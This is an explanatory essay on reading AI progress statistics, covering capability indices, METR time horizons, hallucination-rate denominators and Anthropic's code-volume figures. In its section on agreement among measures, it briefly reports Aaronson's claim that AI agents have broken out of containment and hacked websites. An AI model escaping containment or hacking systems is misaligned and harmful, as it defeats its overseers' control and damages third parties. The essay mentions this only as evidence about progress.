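# Reading AI progress statistics: why one number is ambiguous and what several can show together

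## What the common AI progress statistics measure

People use AI progress statistics to judge how capable artificial intelligence systems are, how fast they are improving and how much they change the work done with them. Most of these statistics concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from very large amounts of text and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. AI companies publish statistics when they release a model, and research groups, public institutes and journalists publish their own. Investors, regulators and forecasters rely on them because no instrument can measure a model's capability directly.

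### The kinds of figure

The most common AI progress statistic is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers compare models by the percentage of tasks each one completes successfully. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software that the model has to fix. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them.

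A capability index is a single number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take to do the task. The two statistics use closely related formulas.

Several companies also report the share of their new code that AI writes. They count the lines or contributions that an AI tool generated and divide by the total, using some rule for how to count code that a person specified, checked and partly rewrote.

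Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a person's or team's output or speed. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning people to different tools and comparing how much they get done. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot of this kind by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains a language model. Some worked with Anthropic's model Fable 5 and others with the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This factor compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

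Experiments like this are expensive, and many uplift figures are instead self-reports, based on people's own estimates of their work. A company might ask its engineers how much longer the past week's work would have taken without AI. Nobody can check their answers, because the engineers don't repeat the work without AI.

Economic figures measure AI progress less directly. Companies report revenue and numbers of users in their accounts, and national statistics offices report employment and output per hour worked.

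### The formula behind a capability index

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its method descends from item response theory, a set of techniques that test designers developed in order to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula, which in simplified notation reads:

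expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, which is how sharply its score rises with the ability it measures. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the gap between capability and difficulty by the discrimination, and σ converts the result into a percentage. Since σ(0) = 1/2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

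Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. Applying the formula to both models on three invented benchmarks gives the following:

| Invented benchmark | Difficulty (D) | Discrimination (a) | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2 | 27% | 75% |
| B | 2.1 | 6 | 5% | 96% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 96% | 99.5% |

The difference in capability is 1.05 in every row. It appears as 48 percentage points on benchmark A, more than 90 on B, and about three on C, which is saturated. A jump in one benchmark's score therefore depends both on how much the models improved and on how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with capability at that point.

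None of the three quantities is known beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that most closely reproduced all the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and its zero point and unit can be chosen freely. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

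The values also change when new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a value of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164. Epoch's October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gives Fable 5.1 a value of 166. Presumably the estimate changed, not the model, because Epoch periodically updates the data and every value depends on all the others. A difference of a point or two between models deserves little attention.

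The overall index depends on the assumption that a single number can represent what a model is able to do. Ho and colleagues say outright that this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. The domain scores that Lee reports show the problem. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose a coding assistant would have picked the weaker of the two at software engineering.

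### Time horizons and their trend

METR's time horizon keeps the S-curve and replaces estimated difficulty with something a stranger to statistics can picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to do them against the clock. The shortest take seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). A task of about an hour asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples. An eight-hour one asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times. They then fitted, for each model:

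probability of success = σ(b × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The formula parallels the index: log h takes the place of capability, log t of difficulty, and the slope b of discrimination, though each model has its own slope, whereas in the index each benchmark has one. The larger difference is that Epoch infers difficulty from how AI models perform, while METR sets it by how long humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that human time gives a unit people understand, but an index without it can include many more benchmarks.

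Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the paper appeared in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Its chance of success therefore rose from 50% to 80% when a task was roughly four times shorter. Because the curve is symmetrical, its chance should fall to about 20% on a task four times longer, or just under four hours. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore often fails at tasks well under an hour and sometimes succeeds at tasks well over an hour.

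The time horizon measures task length by how long a human would take, not, as people often assume, how long a model can run on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a human would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human used for comparison is a competent newcomer with no knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on some of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A long-standing employee would therefore finish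 a "two-hour task" of this kind much sooner.

The horizon has risen steeply since March 2025, when it was about an hour. In January 2026, AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By May, models were becoming too capable for the existing tasks, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on new, longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on work whose answers can be checked, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

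The change from the earlier paper's doubling time of about seven months to the present 3.6 months is less sudden than it looks. The earlier figure (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249) came from a line through all models from 2019 to early 2025. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, they got 104 days, close to the present figure, but thought the window too short to extrapolate from. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling about every four months, but it is unwise to calculate a rate from these endpoints because they were measured on different sets of tasks.

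Most people who disagree about AI progress accept this trend but interpret it differently. Some take its agreement with other measures as a sign that progress is fast in general. Others doubt that the measures have a reliable scale, in which case doubling the horizon may not correspond to any fixed increase in ability. A third group would judge progress by AI's effects outside tests.

### Two inferences behind every figure

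A reader who draws a conclusion from one of these numbers makes two inferences. The first is from the score to the trait tested, such as from 75% on a set of software repairs to skill at repairing similar software. The second is from that trait to whatever the reader cares about, which might be programmers' jobs, the speed of AI research, or the danger from systems that act on their own. Statisticians discuss both inferences as matters of construct validity, which is whether a quantity measures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for time horizons includes whether one capability number and one difficulty number describe the results well, whether human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI, and whether the tasks represent real ones. In their own statistical work, they study predictiveness and comparability and assume that the tasks are representative.

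The inference from score to trait is fairly well studied for METR's time horizon, and it is more reliable for the growth rate than for individual horizons. About four people attempt a typical task. In the set of 228 tasks that METR used for most of 2026, 29% had no usable human timing, so METR used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic timing error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be as low as 12 or as high as 62, if the new tasks have timings of similar quality. Choices in the analysis also affect the horizons, and the effect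 grows as a task set saturates. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

Kwa and colleagues argue that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for machines, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, so the slope doesn't change. ErnestScribbler points out that this would not hold if METR had stronger people timing the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task length and the doubling time would also be wrong. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

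Inferring practical use from the trait is harder, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that marks the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would suggest. Success on the messier tasks still rose about as fast as on the cleaner ones between 2023 and 2025, which gives some support for expecting a similar trend in practical use, though not the same success rate. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, so the comparison didn't cover work as messy as writing a research paper.

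Models have done badly in more recent tests of messy tasks. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate its jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A few tasks at two small organisations are weak evidence about work in general, but they show that a model can lead the index and still fall short of what an employer wants.

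The possible size of the gap is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from converting index scores to horizons, since Naam uses horizons that others extrapolated from the Epoch index. Ho and colleagues found such a conversion reasonably accurate for models up to 2025 (the index accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon), but models have since moved well beyond that range. Still, only a very poor conversion could produce a factor of 33 by itself.

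Counting the code that AI wrote is comparatively easy. Almost all the difficulty is in estimating how much work that code represents, since deciding what to build and checking it may have taken most of the effort. Revenue is close to what an investor cares about, but it is a less direct measure of what the models can do, because sales also depend on prices, marketing and habit.

### How much one result can show

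Suppose the reader is weighing two accounts of what is happening. On the broad account, AI systems are getting better at nearly all intellectual work. On the narrow one, they are getting much better at tasks whose answers can be checked and only slowly better at the rest. A new figure comes out. The amount by which it should change the reader's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, then gives:

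odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The broad and narrow accounts both include rapid improvement on checkable tasks, so the 27-hour horizon could be likely under either. With invented probabilities of 90% under the broad account and 80% under the narrow one, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. A reader who began at even odds would end at 9 to 8, or 53%, in favor of the broad account. Anyone who wants the horizon to count heavily for the broad account has to argue that it was improbable under the narrow one, which is difficult because METR obtained it on checkable tasks.

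How far a result shifts the odds between the two accounts depends on how much more likely it is on one than on the other, not on how surprising it is. Had the result been only 9% likely on the broad account and 8% on the narrow, it would have been very surprising but would have shifted the odds by the same factor of 1.125. A less striking result can shift the odds more. Suppose a failure to design a single useful evaluation was 40% likely on the broad account and 80% on the narrow. Starting again from even odds, that finding would raise the probability of the narrow account to 67%.

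The ratio also falls when a test score is weak evidence of the underlying trait. Suppose models have a trait, such as the ability to plan a research project, with 95% probability on the broad account and 50% on the narrow. If we could observe the trait directly, the ratio would be 1.9. But suppose a model with the trait passes the test 90% of the time and a model without it passes 60% of the time, perhaps because similar problems were in its training data or because the grader is lenient. The chance of a pass is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5% on the broad account and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% on the narrow, and the ratio drops to 1.18. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence for the broad account than the trait itself would be, and readers could not tell this from the score.

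All this assumes that readers can put rough probabilities on a result before they see it. After publication, almost any figure seems to follow from the account they already prefer, and they tend not to estimate how likely the same figure would be if that account were wrong.

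## How one number fits opposite conclusions

Two readers can accept the same figure and still disagree about what it shows, because every figure depends on choices that rarely fit in a headline. These include what to divide by, what equipment to give the model, how often it must succeed and what to compare it with. Readers who know about such a choice can often correct for it with a little arithmetic. Anthropic's report that its engineers produce eight times as much code as in 2024 is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on quantities the company hasn't published.

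### Denominators and test setups

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate from only the questions that the model could not answer correctly, so the rate shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know, instead of declining to answer. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers were false.

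Suppose two invented models each face 1,000 questions. Model A knows more and guesses more freely:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 210 |
| Declined to answer | 123 | 490 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18% | 21% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 20% | 41% |

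Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate but gives fewer false answers. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last row, where A is about twice as trustworthy. The published rate suits someone building a system that should pass a question to a human when the model is unsure.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 400 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 700 right answers and the same 210 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise from 30% to 70%, because the 210 wrong answers would be divided by the 300 questions it didn't get right, down from 700.

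The test setup matters as much as the denominator. It includes the model's instructions, the tools it can use and the software that keeps track of its earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When it came out in March, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified the score. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

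An optimist can argue that the 100% is the better guide to what the model can do, because a business that depends on a model will also adapt its software to it. A sceptic can reply that the test is supposed to show how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, and that people did some of that work when they adapted the setup. Both positions are reasonable, but only the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra. Comparing that 79% with Astra's 100% reverses the order of the two models and credits Astra with whatever the adapted setup contributed.

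### How often the model has to succeed

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses AI to develop AI, that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. They explain in a footnote that this is a time horizon at 50% reliability. METR's horizon for the same model at 80% reliability is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. A programmer who can easily check the result and discard a failure might reasonably plan around the longer figure. Someone who has to rely on unchecked work should plan around the shorter one, or something shorter still, since one failure in five is a lot for most jobs.

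According to the footnote, the trend looks the same at 80%. That can be true across the whole series of models even if two particular models don't fit the pattern. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, though part of the difference may come from changes in METR's task set. A reader who saw only the first figure would think a year's progress was much greater than a reader who saw only the second.

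A stricter rule can also require the same model to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google applied such a rule in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, published in November 2026. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%.

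A single-try score doesn't distinguish consistent errors from random ones. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would get the other 97% right on every try, and its users could learn which questions to avoid. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The score on the real test did fall to 86%, which means that many of the errors were inconsistent. The models failed about 14% of the questions at least once, though they missed only 2% to 4% on any one try. Inconsistent errors are harder for users to guard against because a model may fail a question it has answered correctly before.

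### What the figure compares

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

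A business choosing a model for office work could conclude from the first figure that downloadable models have nearly caught up. An official worried about hackers could conclude from the second that defenders have about half a year before a new offensive ability becomes free to everyone. These conclusions don't conflict, because they concern different abilities. Raschka's figure also depends on which models are compared. He puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, about six months behind, so that is the lag for a buyer who can't use Chinese models.

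A lag in months is also a poor guide to a difference in ability unless the reader knows how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading model's horizon is 1.8 times as long as that of a model three months behind. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be only 1.3 times as long.

### Eight times as much code

By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared code from which the company builds its products and systems. One reader will conclude that the company's research is running several times faster, while another will conclude only that a machine can produce text in bulk, which was already known.

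The introduction to Anthropic's account gives the baseline as 2021–2025, while the detailed discussion gives 2024. Fortune (2026) reported it as the period before 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives the same result. But output rose during 2025, so an eightfold increase over a baseline that included 2025 would mean higher current output. The word "typical" is also imprecise because the figure is a mean, and a minority of engineers who run many AI agents at once could account for much of the rise.

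Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, although its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. Both can be right, because the leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. For example, if Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines and all of another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, it would have written 80% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. The merged lines not credited to Claude include some that it wrote but Anthropic's software failed to recognise, and some that other programs generated automatically, so people typed less than the remaining 20%.

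In October, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90% for September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The apparent rise from 80% in May to more than 90% in September may be partly or wholly due to a change in what Anthropic counted.

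Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it also polled 130 employees from its research teams. For the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers in earlier research overestimated how much AI helped them.

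The fourfold figure is a larger claim than the higher figure for code, because it covers people's whole output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would do equally well without its AI tools if every technical employee could work four hours in each hour without tiring. Most respondents probably didn't have anything so demanding in mind. Outside Anthropic, respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the estimates of two and four don't necessarily conflict.

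### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. The opinion is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. The calculation uses a production function, which is an economist's formula for how much comes out of a process when given amounts go in. The simplest version, known as Cobb–Douglas, is:

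research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of research time that went into coding before AI, and "everything else" covers thinking, planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves everything else unchanged, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa takes β to be 50%, roughly the median value people call reasonable when asked. With M = 8, the factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

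The square root reflects diminishing returns, since each further batch of code adds less when the thinking that directs it has not increased. However, the formula also gives engineers credit for choosing to write so much more. Suppose AI had let them code eight times as fast and they had kept the old mix of code and other work. A job that used to take an hour, half of it coding, would take 30 minutes of other work and just under 4 minutes of coding, so they would do about 1.8 times as much of everything. With that mix, even instant coding would only have doubled their code. Since they actually produced eight times as much, they must have shifted the mix heavily towards code. Kwa infers that the additional code was worth having, which follows only if people divide their time sensibly.

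Kwa found that the result hardly changes if coding and other research work don't combine in the way that Cobb–Douglas assumes. Kwa recalculated it over a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, which is low for complements, high for substitutes and exactly 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. Strong complements are like left and right shoes, where more of one is of little use without more of the other. If the two kinds of work are fairly strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, engineers would have cut coding from 50% of their day to 17%. To produce eight times the code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, and the time saved would multiply research output by 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time on code, write it 4.8 times as fast and multiply output by 2.9.

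This stability is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of the output factor is approximately:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (elasticity − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and 0.08 when M is 8. So the result barely depends on the elasticity when code output has risen about eightfold, but it can depend strongly on the elasticity for other values of M.

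Two other inputs matter far more. One is the share of time that went into coding, and the other is how much of the new code is worth as much, line for line, as the old. The following table applies the Cobb–Douglas formula to several combinations:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | All the new code counts (8×) | Half of it counts (4×) | A third of it counts (2.7×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
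| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The same eightfold rise therefore fits a gain in research output of 30% and a gain of more than 300%. The cases in the lower right of the table are plausible. AI tools tend to write verbose code. In an early METR experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a piece of work when they could use AI. Engineers also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long AI runs and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check.

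AI probably also speeds up important code less than trivial code, so Kwa built a second version of the model that separates high-stakes from low-stakes code. If engineers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold total could come from writing low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Research output would then rise by a factor of 2.5, or by 2.3 to 2.7 for other plausible splits. When Kwa also assumed that AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy, the range fell to 1.8–2.1.

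### Why overall progress can rise by less than two

Anthropic has published its own estimate, which looks much lower. In the April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Mythos Preview, the company said AI's effect on its overall rate of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. It added that AI had mostly sped up the carrying out of engineering work, not research judgement.

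An overall figure below 2 is compatible with researchers who produce 2.8 times as much, because AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. A team that has ideas and code three times as fast still has to wait for the same number of chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

speed-up of overall progress = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

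The second factor is 1 when the aim is to isolate what AI tools contribute. A researcher speed-up of 2.8 then gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, and doubling the speed of overall progress would require a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

It is debatable whether 1.77 is "well short of" 2, but the dates also don't match. The system card appeared at the start of the quarter in which code output reached eight times the old level. Kwa puts output in the previous quarter at 5.8 times, which by the same steps gives an overall speed-up of 1.6. If only a third of the eightfold code counts, the result is 1.3, which easily fits Anthropic's words. The poll figure doesn't fit, because a true fourfold increase in each researcher's output would imply an overall speed-up of 2.1. It would also require work other than coding to have doubled, on top of the eightfold rise in code. This is some reason to trust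 the poll less than the code count, although Greenblatt's exponents are too rough to refute the poll.

### Whether a single figure can settle it

Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, thinks it plausible that individual researchers have become twice as productive. In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, Rush objects that Kwa changed position too much because of one statistic, writing that "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and about half of the code has very little value, then the true increase is 8 / 3, or roughly 2.7 times, and research output has risen by a factor of only about 1.6. Rush also doubts that Kwa has paid enough attention to whose code the figure covers. If much of the growth came from people who build Anthropic's products, the figure would be weak evidence about research.

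Kwa replies that wordier AI code can't explain most of the later growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, but newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. Kwa also prefers a count of code to an estimate of how much faster people write it, because the count reflects what they chose to do with their time. People who found further code useless would presumably have stopped asking for it. Finally, the calculation assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code, which is surely too pessimistic. A speed-up of only 1.3 on the other work would raise the 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate, after all the discounts, is about 2.5.

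The timing argument is good evidence against wordiness as an explanation, but much weaker evidence against low-value code. As AI gets cheaper and needs less supervision, people have reason to use it for less important jobs, so the low-value share could have grown in the same quarters as the total. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of that work is valuable, but a line of it is probably worth less on average than a line someone wrote by hand in 2024.

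Rush's and Kwa's discounts are both guesses, and an eightfold rise in code is about as likely under either. The likelihood ratio between a research gain of 1.6 and one of 2.5 is therefore close to 1, and Rush is right that the figure can't show which is correct. The figure is evidence against a very small gain, however. If half of research time is spent on coding, a rise of only 20% in research output would require more than four-fifths of the new code to be worthless.

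### Forty-five times as much code

The October prospectus gave a much larger figure. In the three months to the end of September, Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported the same figure from the amended November version. Some outlets described this increase in code volume as an increase in productivity. TecStudio's headline was *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), meaning "Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code with 45 times greater productivity".

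By Kwa's simplest formula, 45 times the code gives 6.7 times the research output if half of research time went into coding. With a coding share of 30% the result is 3.1, and with 70% it is 14. The protection against a wrong elasticity has also gone, since the expression in square brackets rises from 0.08 to 3.4. Solving Kwa's equations for the new figure, with the coding share at 50%, gives these results:

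| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output at 45× | Rise in research output at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 | 2.9 |

With eight times as much code, it made little difference which row was true, but with 45 times as much, the answer in the last row is more than three times the answer in the first.

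The assumption that a line of code has kept its value is even more doubtful. Output grew by a factor of 2.3 in one quarter, 1.4 in the next, and more than 5 in the one after that. Anthropic may have given its engineers far more capable agents over the summer, or it may have counted differently. The June figure was for code merged per contributor and the October figure was for code contributed per engineer, which may not be the same thing. People also can't read 45 times as much code as they used to. Kwa warned in July that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it, and that people may choose less sensibly how to spend their time as AI speeds them up.

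Anthropic's two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024, yet the company says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of typing. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the remainder to be no larger than the 2024 output. Either the share is well above 90%, or other programs generate much of the rest, or the two figures count different things.

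The discount can be estimated roughly from another statement in the amended prospectus. Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not current ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the definition requires overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. If Anthropic had not yet reached that point, Greenblatt's formula puts the researcher speed-up below 3.5. In the Cobb–Douglas version, 45 times as much code would then be worth no more than about 12 times the code of 2024, so matching one old line would take at least 3.6 new ones. This minimum is slightly above the discount Rush suggested for the earlier figure.

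Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra bases this view on an outside assessment by METR. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Cotra is right, the discount could be smaller. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations.

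A low elasticity would explain the same facts without any discount. The first row of the table gives a 3.7-fold rise in research output, almost exactly what is needed to double overall progress. But an elasticity that low would also mean that engineers produce code 550 times as fast as in 2024 and spend 4% of their time on it, about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day. Anthropic could test this by asking its engineers how they divide their working hours.

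## The view that agreement among measures shows fast progress

A count of code can't show how much faster Anthropic's research is going, but it is only one of many figures that have risen together. Some readers take the whole set as evidence that AI is improving quickly and in general. They accept that every measure has faults but argue that the faults differ. Answers to one test may have leaked into the training data, a lenient grader may have inflated scores on another, and excitement may have driven up sales. To dismiss the whole set, a sceptic needs all of these explanations to be true at once, which is much less likely than any one of them being true if they are unrelated.

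In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics also keep changing what would convince them. He says that twenty years ago even cautious colleagues would have agreed on certain signs that it was time to worry: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems. Both have now happened. A sign named in advance is better evidence than one chosen afterwards, because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. But these signs didn't specify a rate of progress, so they support the claim that AI has come a long way better than any claim about how fast it is improving now.

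### Anthropic's evidence apart from code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic presents the eightfold rise in code and the staff poll alongside several tests that don't depend on counting code. One is CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun them and confirm that it gets the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Leakage is a worry because the papers are public and a model may have seen them in training.

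Leaked answers would matter less in Anthropic's speed test. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. The score depends on measured running time, so there is no answer key to memorise, although knowing the standard tricks would help.

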